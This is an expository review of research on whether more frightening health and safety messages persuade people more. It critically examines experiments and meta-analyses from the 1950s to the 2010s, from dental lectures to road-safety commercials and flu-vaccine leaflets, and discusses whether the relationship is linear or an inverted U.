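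In 1970, Richard Evans and his colleagues checked junior-high-school pupils' reports of their toothbrushing against a chemical test of how well they had brushed. The two measures disagreed, so relying on the reports alone would have led to a different conclusion about the pupils' behaviour. Fukada classified the experiment as showing no overall effect of fear on intentions, reported brushing or actual brushing.

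Other researchers also failed to reproduce the original decline, although Stuteville writes that experimenters had reproduced it several times. Fukada's table contains ten later dental entries, published between 1954 and 1977. Five favour the more frightening message on at least one measure, five show no difference, and none favours the milder message overall. Some of the gains were in small actions rather than daily habits. Stern cites one experiment in which the harsher message led more people to pick up a free toothbrush and another in which it led more people to obtain a pamphlet, but it did not change how people brushed in either experiment.

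### Higbee's review and the missing scale

By the end of the 1960s, experiments had produced conflicting results. Fukada's table of overall effects lists 29 experiments published by 1970. The more frightening message was more persuasive in 12 of them, 13 showed no difference, and two had mixed results. The milder message was more persuasive in the other two, Janis and Feshbach's dental experiment and Janis and Terwilliger's smoking experiment.

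This count makes it look unlikely that persuasion generally falls as fear rises, but it is much weaker evidence on whether the relationship is an inverted U. Most of the experiments compared only two messages, which cannot reveal a peak, and some used small samples. Hewgill and Miller, for example, divided their 90 parents among four versions of the interview, or about 22 per version.

Kenneth Higbee reviewed the research in 1969 and suggested that the results disagreed because the studies differed in their topics, media, audiences and measures of persuasion. A lecture to teenagers about their gums, for example, may well work differently from a film shown to adult smokers. But Higbee did not test whether these differences accounted for the results.

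Fukada did so 15 years later, with a larger set of studies, and had limited success. The audience and the measure of persuasion made no detectable difference to the overall effect of fear. The medium made some difference, but Fukada could not identify why. The clearest pattern was that three of the four experiments with negative or mixed results were about smoking. Fukada considered whether smoking was more familiar, important or personally involving than the other topics, and found that none of these explained the pattern.

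Stuteville's explanation was that smokers have an entrenched habit to defend, whereas a tetanus injection takes a single visit to a clinic. But smokers often responded well to strong warnings. Stern cites four studies in which a harsher message strengthened smokers' intentions to cut down more than a milder one did.

"High" and "low" fear also meant different things in different experiments, a problem that sorting the experiments by topic or audience could not solve. Janis and Feshbach varied how personally and vividly a lecture described disease. Hewgill and Miller added statements about dead and injured relatives, and in another 1965 experiment Leventhal and Niles varied how long people watched a road-safety film, from 8 to 32 minutes.

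The studies also differed in how much more frightening the harsher message was than the milder one. For 40 studies published up to the early 1980s, Boster and Mongeau correlated the version of the message people received with how afraid they said they were. The correlations ranged from 0.17, where the harsher message was barely more frightening, to 0.81, where it was much more frightening. Without a shared scale of fear, a reviewer could not place the dental lecture and the tetanus booklet on the same curve, let alone locate a threshold between them.

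A shared scale might not have been enough, because the effect of a frightening message could depend on which recommended action the researchers measured. In 1966, Leventhal and Jean Watts showed visitors to a health exposition one of three films about smoking and lung cancer. Rosenthal describes the mildest as charts and diagrams. The middle version added the story of a man who learns from an X-ray that he has cancer, and the harshest also showed part of the operation to remove his lung. All the visitors then heard the same advice to stop smoking and get a free chest X-ray down the hall.

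People who saw the harshest film cut down most on cigarettes over the next six months, but they were the least likely to get the X-ray. If fear of what the film showed caused both results, the same amount of fear was too much for one recommendation but not for the other. Leventhal and Watts suspected that the film had made people afraid of the X-ray itself, since the man in it had gone for one and then lost a lung.

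## Meta-analyses that compare more fear with less

By 1970, reviewers had dozens of conflicting experiments and could do little more than count how many favoured the harsher message. Meta-analysis let them calculate an average effect instead. Most researchers who have calculated one since 1982 have found that more frightening messages persuade people more than less frightening ones. But most of the experiments behind these averages could not have detected a point past which more fear persuades less, so the averages don't prove that the relationship between fear and persuasion is linear, as people often claim.

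### What a comparison of two levels misses

Suppose persuasion follows an inverted U, scoring 0 with no message, 10 with a medium-fear message and 6 with a high-fear one. A researcher who tests only the high-fear message against no message finds a gain of 6. If she drew a straight line between those two results, she would estimate 3 for the medium message, when the true score is 10.

Combining many such studies doesn't solve the problem. Suppose ten studies measure the same curve. Four compare no message with high fear (+6 each), four compare no message with medium fear (+10 each), and two compare medium with high fear (−4 each). The average is (24 + 40 − 8) / 10 = 5.6, so a reviewer would conclude that more fear persuades people more, and the two studies that found a decline would look like outliers. If two studies made the first comparison, two the second and six the third, the average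 would be 0.8. The curve is the same, but the average falls because the experimenters chose different comparisons.

With a third level, a researcher can measure the curve's bend as well as its slope. Statisticians call this bend the quadratic effect, and it is zero for a straight line. In the example, the medium message is 7 points above 3, the halfway point between no message and high fear. But a curve can bend without being an inverted U. If persuasion were 0, 6 and 6, the medium message would be 3 points above the halfway point, but the curve would level off instead of falling.

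### The meta-analyses from 1982 to 2007

Tannenbaum and colleagues list earlier meta-analyses going back to Stephen Sutton's in 1982. They report that the meta-analyses that tested the linear hypothesis against the inverted U consistently favoured the linear one.

In 1984, Boster and Mongeau found an average correlation of 0.21 between depicted fear and attitudes across 25 experiments with 3,892 people. For behaviour, the average was 0.10 across 15 experiments with 3,080 people. If the groups in each experiment are the same size, these correlations are equivalent to a d of about 0.43 for attitudes and 0.20 for behaviour. Individual results ranged from −0.25 to 0.63 for attitudes and from −0.36 to 0.69 for behaviour.

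Boster and Mongeau also tested whether the relationship was curved, using the experiments with at least three levels of fear. The quadratic effect averaged 0.09 for attitudes (14 experiments) and 0.03 for behaviour (eight experiments). They judged both within sampling error of zero and concluded that the relationship was linear.

This was a weaker test than it sounds. For attitudes, Boster and Mongeau compared the 0.09 with the sampling error of one experiment of average size (147 people). The average of 14 experiments is much more precise than that, so a small bend could be real. But none of the 14 values was below zero, which suggests that they recorded the size of each bend but not its direction. If so, chance alone would produce an average of up to about 0.07 even if every true relationship were a straight line, so the 0.09 is not much more than noise. It also doesn't indicate whether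 the curve is an inverted U or an upright one. Boster and Mongeau add that just one of the sizeable bends had the predicted shape, in a 1973 experiment with only 60 people.

Many of the experimenters also varied fear only within a narrow range, which makes both a slope and a peak in persuasion harder to detect. Messages designed to be more frightening did frighten people more, but the correlation between depicted and experienced fear averaged only 0.36.

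The effect on attitudes averaged 0.32 in the 12 experiments whose participants had volunteered and 0.07 in the eight whose participants had not. A campaign's audience usually hasn't volunteered, so the lower figure may be the better guide. The effect on behaviour was larger among participants who hadn't volunteered, but Boster and Mongeau had too few experiments to draw a conclusion from that difference.

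In *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), Witte and Mike Allen found that strong fear appeals convinced people that a threat was serious and likely, and persuaded them more than weak ones did. Strong appeals also provoked more defensive avoidance. These findings are compatible because, as in McGuire's theory, a stronger appeal can put off some people and still persuade more people overall.

Natascha de Hoog, Wolfgang Stroebe and John de Wit argued in *The Impact of Vulnerability to and Severity of a Health Risk* (2007) that defensive thinking helps a fear appeal. Someone who feels at risk from flu wants to believe that the vaccine works, so she reads the arguments for it generously. Their meta-analysis was broadly consistent with this. It also treated the severity of a threat separately from the reader's susceptibility to it, whereas earlier reviewers had usually combined the two as "fear".

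### The 2015 meta-analysis

Tannenbaum and colleagues assembled a much larger collection. They searched up to February 2015, screened 430 reports and kept 127 articles, which covered 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Every study was an experiment in which one group received a frightening message and another received a less frightening one, a neutral one or none.

When an experiment had several groups, Tannenbaum and colleagues compared the most frightening message with the least frightening alternative. For the alternative, they used a group that had seen no message if there was one, then a group that had seen a neutral message, and then one that had seen a mild fear appeal. The main average therefore left out the middle groups, and only 21 of the 248 samples had a middle level of fear. The average d of 0.29 measures the difference between the two ends of the range each experimenter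 chose.

It also mixes two questions, whether a frightening message beats no message and whether it beats a milder one. Tannenbaum's dissertation, which uses the same data, reports the comparisons separately. The 95% confidence intervals for d were 0.21 to 0.29 against a milder message, 0.29 to 0.38 against a neutral one, and 0.18 to 0.27 against no message. The first comparison is the most useful for choosing between two drafts, and it suggests that the more frightening one will usually do a little better.

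The intervals show no sign that a harsh message beats silence by more than it beats a mild message, as one would expect if persuasion rose steadily with fear. But the comparisons come from different studies, with different topics and messages, so they are not three points on one curve. For example, Tannenbaum suggests that experimenters who used neutral comparison messages may also have written more frightening fear appeals.

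In the 71 samples where researchers had measured experienced fear, the frightening messages produced a large increase in fear (d = 1.00) and a fairly small increase in persuasion (d = 0.30).

### Negative results behind a positive average

The studies' results varied far more than chance would explain. Tannenbaum and colleagues estimated that about 85% of the variation (I²) reflected real differences between studies.

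Their figures allow a rough estimate of how large those differences are. The standard error of the average is about 0.033, and multiplying it by the square root of 248 gives a standard deviation of about 0.52 for the results. Chance alone would produce about 0.24 in samples of typical size. Subtracting the variance due to chance leaves a standard deviation of about 0.46 for the true effects. If these follow a bell curve around 0.29, roughly a quarter of them are below zero.

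The individual results fit this estimate. The more frightening message did worse in 70 of the 248 samples. Many of those samples were small, so their negative results may be noise, but 12 of the results were statistically significant, according to Tannenbaum's dissertation. If fear never made a difference, chance would produce about six such results, and it should produce fewer if fear usually helps, so some of the 12 are probably real.

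Tannenbaum and colleagues call any negative effect a backfire, which is too broad when the comparison group also received a fear appeal. The most negative result in their collection (−1.57) comes from the smokers in Leventhal and Watts's X-ray experiment. They all saw a film, so even the harshest film may have led more smokers to get an X-ray than no film would have.

The claim that fear appeals never backfire is about averages. Tannenbaum and colleagues grouped the samples by message, recommended behaviour and audience, and no group had an average effect significantly below zero. The lowest average was −0.11, from 18 samples in which the message mentioned death and asked people to give up something that supports their self-esteem, such as tanning. Its confidence interval ran from −0.41 to 0.18, which includes both a moderate loss and a small gain.

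Their method also made differences between groups hard to find. They called two groups equally affected whenever the confidence intervals overlapped, but two intervals can overlap slightly even when a direct test would find a significant difference. For example, when researchers measured outcomes the same day, messages that used the word "death" had an average effect of 0.16, compared with 0.34 for other messages. The difference of 0.18 has a confidence interval of about 0.03 to 0.33. This is only weak evidence that mentioning death weakens a message, because it is one of many possible comparisons and the pattern reversed when researchers waited between one day and two weeks to measure outcomes.

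### How bad the harm is and how likely it is

Tannenbaum and colleagues also sorted the samples by whether the harsher message raised severity, susceptibility or both.

| What the harsher message raised | Samples | Average d | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity only | 125 | 0.23 | 0.13 to 0.33 |
| Susceptibility only | 20 | 0.43 | 0.08 to 0.79 |
| Both | 78 | 0.39 | 0.28 to 0.50 |
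| Neither | 17 | 0.12 | −0.03 to 0.27 |

Susceptibility alone has the highest average, but that average comes from only 20 samples, and its confidence interval contains the whole interval for severity alone. The comparison of severity alone with both together is more informative, and messages that raised both did better by 0.16 (confidence interval about 0.01 to 0.31). For the flu leaflet, this suggests that a writer who has already described a patient in intensive care might gain more by explaining how often students catch flu than by describing a second patient. The evidence is indirect, since few experimenters tested the two additions side by side, and the studies in each row also differ in topic and audience.

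De Hoog and colleagues' theory predicts more specifically that raising susceptibility alone will change people's intentions and behaviour but not their attitudes. Tannenbaum and colleagues report in their article that the data support this, but the confidence interval for the effect on attitudes ran from −0.51 to 1.47, which is too wide to show whether attitudes changed. In the dissertation, Tannenbaum analysed the same data on the assumption that all the studies share one true effect. The interval was then 0.14 to 0.53, which excludes zero and so contradicts the prediction. That assumption is hard to defend when results vary so much, so the prediction remains effectively untested.

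### Whether missing studies inflate the average

Studies in which a message worked are easier to publish than studies in which it did nothing. If the latter go unpublished, a meta-analysis of the rest will overestimate the effect. The bias is usually worst among small studies, because a small study reaches statistical significance only if the effect it measures is large.

Tannenbaum and colleagues checked whether unsuccessful studies were missing by using a funnel plot, which graphs each study's effect against its precision. If small ones are missing, the plot is lopsided. Theirs looked symmetrical, and effect size was almost uncorrelated with standard error (−0.02). The effects also roughly followed a bell curve, as one would expect if nobody had filtered them.

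The average was 0.27 when Tannenbaum used the method that gives large studies the most weight, hardly lower than 0.29. The six samples with more than 500 people averaged 0.23, although their effects ranged from −0.10 to 0.67. These comparisons also suggest that small, selectively published studies didn't create most of the effect, because both averages should be much lower if they had.

These checks detect only some kinds of bias. A funnel plot stays symmetrical if journals reject unsuccessful studies of every size, and large real differences between studies can hide a gap in the plot. Only 9% of the articles were unpublished. The average effect was just as large in samples from outside journals as in those from journals (0.32 compared with 0.28), but only 22 samples came from outside journals. One of them, from a dissertation on a human papillomavirus vaccine, had an effect of 3.01, the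 largest in the collection. Without it, the average for this group would be roughly 0.2.

Missing statistics may matter as much as missing studies, because researchers often omit the details of results that are not significant. Tannenbaum and colleagues wrote to the researchers behind 39 articles that lacked the necessary statistics, and received usable data for three. Boster and Mongeau had handled the same problem by calculating each effect twice, once assuming the unreported results were zero and once assuming they were as large as possible without reaching significance. The two estimates never differed by more than a few hundredths, but the method works only for studies that report something.

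The confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.35 is also probably a little too narrow. Tannenbaum and colleagues treated the 248 samples as independent, but many came from the same laboratory and used the same message. Eight came from one experiment that Fukada published in 1983, and all eight favoured the frightening message by 0.55 to 1.10.

A selection model would be a stronger check. It estimates how much more likely significant results were to be published and adjusts the average accordingly, but Tannenbaum and colleagues did not report one. Later researchers have generally treated the positive average as established and asked which kinds of efficacy information improve a fear appeal. Limbu and Huhmann did not test the average in their 2024 review of vaccination messages, because they counted significant results instead of averaging effects. The average therefore seems likely to remain positive,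 though the true figure could well be somewhat below 0.29.

### How "more beats less" became "linear"

*Do Scare Tactics Work?*, an early summary from the Association for Psychological Science of what appears to be the same project, reports a "positive, linear effect of fear" across 278 samples. The studies compared a fear message with a control that had no, low or moderate fear. A positive average from such comparisons shows that the more frightening message usually persuaded more. The imaginary reviewer found the same thing when averaging ten studies of an inverted U.

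Tannenbaum and colleagues were more careful in their 2015 article than they had been before. They tested high against moderate fear separately, found no reliable difference, and wrote that strictly speaking they had not found support for either the linear hypothesis or the inverted U. Yet they closed by advising that fear appeals are particularly effective when they depict "relatively high amounts of fear". In the main analysis, "relatively high" means only higher than the comparison group, which in many cases saw no fear appeal, but a reader could easily take the advice to mean that the most frightening draft is the best one.

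The average also mostly reflects immediate effects, because researchers measured outcomes on the day people saw the message in about four fifths of the samples. University students made up 145 of the 248 samples, and the average effect was 0.34 for them but 0.14 for samples from the general population. Tannenbaum and colleagues again treat these effects as equal because their confidence intervals overlap, but the difference of 0.20 has a confidence interval of about 0.03 to 0.37, which excludes zero. Fear appeals also had about twice the effect when they asked for a single action, such as getting a vaccination (0.43), as when they asked for a repeated one, such as exercising regularly (0.21).

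Health was the subject in 202 of the samples. The average was similar for other subjects (0.31 compared with 0.28), but most of those were also dangers that individuals could avoid themselves, such as road accidents. Only 13 samples concerned the environment or society, and their average was 0.24, with a confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.45. Frightening messages probably help there too, but the benefit could be negligible or larger than the average for health.

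## Experiments with three or more levels of fear

An experimenter needs at least three levels of fear to tell whether persuasion keeps rising, levels off or falls. Only 21 of the 248 samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues used to estimate their overall effect of 0.29 had that many levels. On average, the high-fear messages in those samples persuaded people about as much as the moderate ones. The researchers took this as a sign of a plateau, but the results are so scattered that they fit all three hypotheses.

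### How the 21 samples qualified

The three messages have to come from one experiment because researchers have no shared scale of fear. For example, in *Internal External Locus of Control as a Moderator of Fear Appeals*, Burnett (1981) gave 161 residents of the American Midwest one of four fear messages about a health maintenance organisation, a type of health insurance plan. The harshest message may well have been less frightening than another experimenter's mild message about lung cancer.

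Tannenbaum and colleagues also required three levels of fear, not counting neutral messages, so they excluded experiments with only a high-fear, a low-fear and a neutral message. The 21 samples came from 11 articles published between 1965 and 2013 on subjects including tetanus, dieting, marijuana, speeding and sunscreen. The high-fear and moderate-fear groups had 3,185 people in total, but 13 of the samples had fewer than 50 people in each group.

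### High fear against moderate fear

For each sample, Tannenbaum and colleagues calculated d for the most frightening message compared with the middle one. A clearly positive average would have supported the linear hypothesis, and a clearly negative one would have supported the inverted U. The average was −0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.34 to 0.24. I² was about 93%, compared with about 85% for all 248 samples.

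They suggested that depicted fear has a maximum effective value, and called this a modified version of the linear hypothesis. Their summary table lists "partial support" for the linear model. That rating is generous, because in the same table the linear model predicts that high fear will do better than moderate fear. Elsewhere in the article, they concede that they found support for neither model.

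Ten of the 21 effects are negative, nine are positive and two are zero, so the median is zero. They range from −2.58 to 1.06. The lowest comes from 59 previously vaccinated students in the 1965 tetanus experiment. The plain average is −0.06 with this sample and 0.06 without it.

The −2.58 is hard to believe. If Tannenbaum and colleagues calculated it with the method they describe for converting odds into d, the odds of getting vaccinated were about 107 times as high after the moderate message as after the high-fear one. That would mean something like 27 of the 30 students in the moderate group got vaccinated, compared with two of the 29 in the high-fear group. But Leventhal and colleagues, who ran the experiment, reported that the level of fear did not affect vaccination, so the figure may be an error. Without this sample, the published effects and group sizes give a weighted average of about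 0.07, with a confidence interval from roughly −0.14 to 0.27.

Two well-known experiments are missing from the 21. One is Janis and Feshbach's 1953 dental experiment, which had three levels of fear. Tannenbaum and colleagues cite it but left it out of the whole meta-analysis without giving a reason. They included a 1954 article by Janis and Feshbach on personality differences, so they may have wanted to avoid counting the same students twice. The strong dental lecture did worse than the moderate one by a d of about 0.39. Including that result would make little difference, moving the average from −0.05 to about −0.07.

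The other is Leventhal and Watts's 1966 experiment with three films about lung cancer. It is in the main analysis but not among the 21 samples, perhaps because Tannenbaum and colleagues counted the mildest film, which showed charts and diagrams, as a neutral message.

### Why an average near zero is weak evidence for a plateau

In the full meta-analysis, the most frightening message was more persuasive than a milder fear appeal by about 0.25. If persuasion rises in a straight line and a moderate message lies halfway between a mild one and a harsh one, the step from moderate to high fear should add about 0.12. A gain or a loss of that size is well inside the interval from −0.34 to 0.24. The result rules out a large average gain or loss from the extra fear, but few defenders of either hypothesis need an effect that large to be right.

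A single experiment would need nearly 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a step of 0.12. The largest sample in the table, made up of marijuana users, had groups of 414 and 441.

Tannenbaum's dissertation analyses the same 21 samples and gives an average of 0.02, with a much narrower interval from −0.05 to 0.09. The calculation assumes that extra fear has the same true effect in every experiment. The results differ far too much for that, so the narrow interval is not good evidence for a plateau. The assumption also gives the marijuana users more than a quarter of the total weight, compared with about 6% in the published analysis, which allows the true effect to vary.

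The published interval implies that the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.6. If they follow a bell curve, only about a quarter of them lie between −0.2 and 0.2, or about two fifths without the doubtful tetanus sample. So in most of these experiments, making the message harsher probably helped or hurt noticeably, and the gains and losses cancelled out in the average.

A plateau also requires persuasion to rise before it levels off. Tannenbaum and colleagues inferred that rise from all 248 samples. In the 21 samples alone, the most frightening message was more persuasive than the least frightening alternative by a simple average of only 0.13 (interval about −0.20 to 0.46), and the median difference was zero.

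Subtracting one published effect from the other gives a rough idea of how the middle group compared with the lowest one. This is possible for 19 of the samples, but not for the two tetanus samples, because their published effects measure different outcomes. The table counts any difference, however small.

| Persuasion from lowest to highest fear | Samples |
|---|---|
| Rises throughout | 4 |
| Rises, then falls | 4 |
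| Falls, then rises | 4 |
| Falls throughout | 5 |
| No difference | 2 |

If fear made no difference, chance alone would make persuasion rise and then fall in about six of the 17 samples with any difference between groups, fall and then rise in about six, rise throughout in about three, and fall throughout in about three. The actual counts are close to these, so they provide no evidence for any of the three hypotheses. They don't show that fear is irrelevant either, because most of the samples were small enough for chance to hide a modest trend.

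Tannenbaum and colleagues also question whether the high-fear messages actually frightened people more than the moderate ones. If adding a second gruesome photograph doesn't make readers more afraid, every theory predicts that the two messages will be equally persuasive.

### Chu's talks about roundworm

The largest positive effect in the table comes from *Fear Arousal, Efficacy, and Imminency* (1966), by Godwin Chu. In the experiment, 1,204 schoolchildren in Taiwan heard talks about roundworm, an intestinal parasite, and could then say whether they wanted to take a drug for it. Across 18 versions of the talk, Chu varied how bad, likely and imminent the harm sounded and how effective the drug sounded. There were also two control groups.

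Tannenbaum and colleagues divide the experiment into three samples according to how effective the drug sounded. The high-threat talk scored 1.06 higher than the moderate one when efficacy was low, 0.18 lower when efficacy was medium, and 0.36 higher when efficacy was high. They also compare the high-threat talk with a lower group, which appears to have heard the low-threat talk, judging by the number of children in it. These figures give an approximate curve for each level of efficacy. Each row below starts from zero at low threat, so the rows show the effect of adding threat but not which drug was more popular.

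| Efficacy of the drug | Low threat | Moderate threat | High threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | −0.70 | 0.36 |
| Medium | 0 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| High | 0 | 1.35 | 1.71 |
| Average | 0 | 0.45 | 0.86 |

The average rises in almost a straight line, which agrees with Chu's conclusion that more children wanted the drug as the threat increased. But none of the three rows above it follows a straight line. With a highly effective drug, persuasion rises steeply and then more slowly. With a moderately effective one, it rises and then dips, but the dip is small enough to be chance. With a weak drug, it falls and then rises, the opposite of an inverted U.

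The lower two of these rows fit both Janis's revised theory, in which a better remedy raises the level of fear at which persuasion peaks, and Witte's model, in which only people with less efficacy reach the critical point. But the results for the weak drug contradict both theories, which predict that high threat should do worst when the drug barely works. With that drug, the step from moderate to high threat added more persuasion than anywhere else, and the high-threat talk persuaded more than the low-threat one.

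Rogers's theory fits the results better if we ignore the moderate talks. It multiplies threat by efficacy, so the gain from low to high threat should grow with the drug's effectiveness, and it did, from 0.36 to 0.52 to 1.71. None of the theories, including Rogers's, can explain why the moderate talk about a weak drug did so badly.

The odd result comes from one group of 125 children. It is too extreme to be explained by which individual children happened to be in the group, since the confidence interval for the 1.06 runs from about 0.78 to 1.34. But the 20 groups averaged about 60 children each, the size of a large school class. If whole classes heard the same talk together, an unusual class or a sceptical teacher could have produced the dip, and the interval would be much too narrow. This group is therefore a poor basis for a new theory, and the 1.06 is not strong support for the linear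 hypothesis.

Chu also found that children tended to play down the danger when the drug was ineffective. According to Stern, this defensive reaction grew as the threat increased. The high-threat talk still persuaded more children than the low-threat talk did. The milder talks persuaded fewer children, but those who heard them were better able to resist a later message arguing the other side. Janis and Feshbach had found the same advantage with their milder dental lectures.

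### Were the messages frightening enough?

A defender of the inverted U can accept every result so far and still argue that no experiment has frightened people enough for persuasion to decline. Frightening people that badly would raise ethical problems, and it may be impossible with a leaflet.

In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Shu Scott Li and James Dillard describe an experiment from one of the 11 articles, in which Hye Jin Yoon and Spencer Tinkham tested low-fear, medium-fear and high-fear advertisements for sunscreen. Readers' average fear never passed the midpoint of the scale, even for the high-fear version. Li and Dillard point out that such an experiment could not reveal a drop in persuasion that happens only when people are very afraid.

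They also write that the high-fear advertisement persuaded people the most, but the effects Tannenbaum and colleagues calculated from the same experiment don't support this. Compared with the medium version, the high-fear version did better in two samples (0.30 and 0.19) and worse in the other two (−0.13 and −0.48), for an average of −0.03.

Li and Dillard then argue that fear should be compared with what people report about real disasters, not with the midpoint of a scale. *How Scary Are Threat Appeals* gives standardised scores, based on people's own ratings of their fear, of 2.15 for experimental messages (80 samples, 6,738 people) and 2.01 for real events (19 samples, 4,928 people). Li and Dillard concluded that experimenters had reached extreme levels of fear and would have seen persuasion fall if such fear reduced it. They advise making health messages more frightening.

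Messages about chlamydia or speeding get fear ratings at least as high as those for a war, probably because people use the rating scale differently in the two settings. A student may circle 5 out of 7 because a message about chlamydia was alarming for a leaflet, while a hurricane survivor who circles 5 may be comparing that night with the worst moments of her life. Both answers are honest, but they don't show that the two people were equally afraid.

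Standardising the ratings doesn't solve this and may add another problem. A common method divides the average rating by the standard deviation. Suppose readers of a message average 3 points above the bottom of the scale with a standard deviation of 1.4, while people in a disaster average 4 points above it with a standard deviation of 2. The standardised scores are 2.14 and 2.0, so the message appears slightly more frightening even though people rated the disaster a point higher. Ratings of disasters could easily vary more, because one person may have lost a house while another only heard the wind.

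The timing of the ratings also matters. Experimenters can ask readers how they feel within a minute of finishing a message, but disaster researchers usually reach people days or months later, when much of the fear has passed or people have to recall it. Li and Dillard's SPSP article gives no timings for the disaster studies. If most of the ratings came well after the event, the 2.01 measures the fear that remained, and we can learn little from the comparison about how afraid people were at the peak.

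Even if the two scores were fully comparable, the conclusion would not follow. Li and Dillard rely on earlier meta-analyses for their claim that persuasion did not fall at high levels of fear, but most of the experiments in those meta-analyses compared only two messages. Their comparison would instead be evidence against backfire, because it would mean that people as frightened as disaster survivors still moved, on average, towards the recommended action.

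Tannenbaum and colleagues recommend a more direct test, in which experimenters use a wide range of messages and measure how afraid each one makes people. With a fear rating from every reader, a researcher could check that the harshest message frightened people more than the moderate one before testing whether it persuaded them more.

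## Studies that track one person's fear over time

Even an experiment with three levels of fear compares different people. Shen and Dillard argued in 2014 that such comparisons can't test the drive model, because the model describes how fear rises and then subsides within one person. They found no adequate test of that sequence, six decades after Hovland, Janis and Kelley proposed the model. In the tests they and others have since run, people whose fear rose and fell more sharply were more persuaded. Researchers call this rise and fall an inverted U, but it charts one person's fear over time, so it doesn't show the level of fear beyond which a campaign's message would persuade less.

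### Two readers with the same peak

Suppose Ana and Ben read the flu leaflet and rate their fear from 0 to 4 at three points: before they start, after the part about the danger, and after the recommendation. Ana's ratings are 0.5, 3 and 1, and Ben's are 0.5, 3 and 3. The drive model predicts that the leaflet will persuade Ana, because the recommendation calmed her, but not Ben, who is still frightened.

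Most experimenters ask about fear only once, after the message ends. Shen and Dillard assume that people then report the most fear they felt. If Ana's and Ben's fear both peaked at 3, they would both answer 3, and the study would treat them as equally frightened. If Ana then got vaccinated and Ben didn't, the difference would look like random variation.

That assumption is only roughly right. In a 2004 study of road-safety commercials by John Rossiter and Jennifer Thornton, single ratings of tension correlated 0.71 with the peaks that a separate group recorded while watching. In *Fear Responses to Threat Appeals* (2017), Dillard, Li and colleagues found that people with higher peaks also gave higher single ratings, but that these ratings poorly matched their actual fear at either the peak or the end. If people instead averaged their peak and final fear, Ana would answer 2 and Ben 3. A standard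 study would then record Ben as more frightened, although the description of flu had frightened them equally.

### Road-safety commercials with and without relief

Rossiter and Thornton had people turn a dial between "relief" and "tension" while watching seven anti-speeding commercials. The dial took 10 readings a second. For a second experiment, they picked two of the commercials that had produced different patterns of tension. In *Trike*, a child on a tricycle steers into the street and a speeding driver hits him. Viewers' tension rose and stayed high. In *Pizza*, a speeding car hits a pedestrian, a surgeon explains how speed caused the injury, and after a slow-motion replay the surgeon advises people to slow down. Viewers' tension rose and fell twice.

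In the second experiment, people watched one of the two commercials once a week for three weeks and then took a simulated driving test. Shen and Dillard report that by then both commercials had led people to drive more slowly than a group that had seen neither. Rossiter and Thornton found that *Pizza* lowered speeds from the start, whereas *Trike* initially raised them and never lowered them as far. With repeated viewing, tension during *Trike* also began to drop near the end. Rossiter and Thornton attributed this to viewers learning to expect the crash, which turned the shock into tension followed by relief.

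They considered this strong support for the drive model. But the tension curves and driving scores came from different people, so nobody could check whether the viewers who felt relief were the ones who slowed down. The commercials also differed in more than their endings. *Pizza* had a surgeon who explained the danger and told people what to do, which might have worked even if viewers had stayed tense.

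Algie and Rossiter (2010), in *Fear patterns*, recorded young drivers' reactions to 12 commercials and distinguished patterns of fear with full relief, partial relief and no relief. They did not measure persuasion, so their study shows that commercials produce different fear patterns but not that these differences affect persuasion.

*The Effectiveness of Threat-only messages versus Threat-and-Efficacy Messages* (2004) reports a better-controlled experiment, in which 180 Australian drivers aged 17 to 28 each watched one of nine commercials. Four were frightening, four were the same commercials with only advice to slow down added, and one had nothing to do with road safety. The drivers then estimated the speed they would choose in 10 filmed driving scenes. Those who had seen the added advice chose lower speeds, especially young men who habitually sped, but the difference was not statistically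 significant in the whole sample. With 80 drivers in each of the two groups compared, the experiment would often fail to detect an effect smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations. If the advice did help, it may have done so by informing drivers rather than by relieving their fear.

*The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (Carey, McDermott and Sarma, 2013) combined 13 experiments with a total of 3,044 participants. The messages greatly increased fear (a correlation of 0.64) but had no significant effect on driving in laboratory tests. Many of the messages may have offered no relief from the fear, which could explain the result under the drive model, but this would need a separate test.

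### Fitting a curve to each reader

Shen and Dillard list four requirements for testing the drive model properly. Researchers must measure fear at least three times, because two measurements can only show a straight line. Fear must rise and fall in at least some people, and the curves must differ from person to person. The analysis must also relate each person's curve to how much the message persuaded them.

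Dillard and Anderson's flu-leaflet data met all the requirements except the last, because *The role of fear in persuasion* had tested the rise, the peak and the decline separately. Shen and Dillard therefore re-analysed the data with latent growth-curve modelling. This method describes each person's fear ratings by where they start, how steeply they first climb and how sharply they then bend. It then tests whether people whose ratings bend more are also more persuaded.

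With three equally spaced ratings, the bend is the middle rating minus the average of the other two. The table adds Carla, another invented reader, who finds the leaflet only slightly frightening.

| Reader | Before | After the danger | After the recommendation | Bend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 2.25 |
| Ben | 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 1.25 |
| Carla | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Ana has the largest bend, as the drive model requires. But Ben, who never calmed down, has a larger bend than Carla, whose fear fell back to its starting level. The bend gets larger when fear subsides and when its peak is higher. A link between the bend and persuasion could therefore come from relief, the intensity of the fear, or both.

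Average fear among the 361 students in the flu study rose from 0.30 to 1.30, then fell to 0.54. Shen and Dillard found that students whose fear curve bent more had more favourable attitudes to vaccination (a coefficient of 0.16, on roughly the same scale as a correlation). Students with higher peak fear also had a larger increase in their intention to get vaccinated (0.12). Shen and Dillard treated these as two separate effects and called the link between the curve and attitudes the first satisfactory test of the drive model's prediction.

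The published correlations suggest that the two effects may be one. The bend, calculated directly from the ratings, correlates 0.87 with peak fear, so the two are nearly the same measure. Each also correlates 0.20 with attitude. To isolate relief, we can compare students who had the same peak but ended with different levels of fear. By this estimate, a student like Ana would rate vaccination only about 0.1 points higher than one like Ben on a seven-point scale, with a confidence interval from roughly −0.3 to 0.5. Relief might still help a little, but these data provide hardly any evidence that it does. Dillard and Anderson's original analysis also found no discernible effect of the decline in fear.

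Another result is hard to explain with the drive model. If the recommendation persuades people by reducing their fear, then fear should fall more in readers who believe the vaccine works and that they can get it than in readers who don't. Shen and Dillard's first version of the full model linked these beliefs to the fear curve, but it fitted the data badly, so they removed the link. The beliefs correlated with attitude (0.48) much more strongly than peak fear did, but apparently not because they reduced fear.

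### Fear of needles

Janis had suggested that different kinds of people have different curves. To test a version of this, Shen and Dillard split the students by how afraid they were of needles. The bend predicted attitude among the more fearful half (0.28), but not significantly among the rest (0.07).

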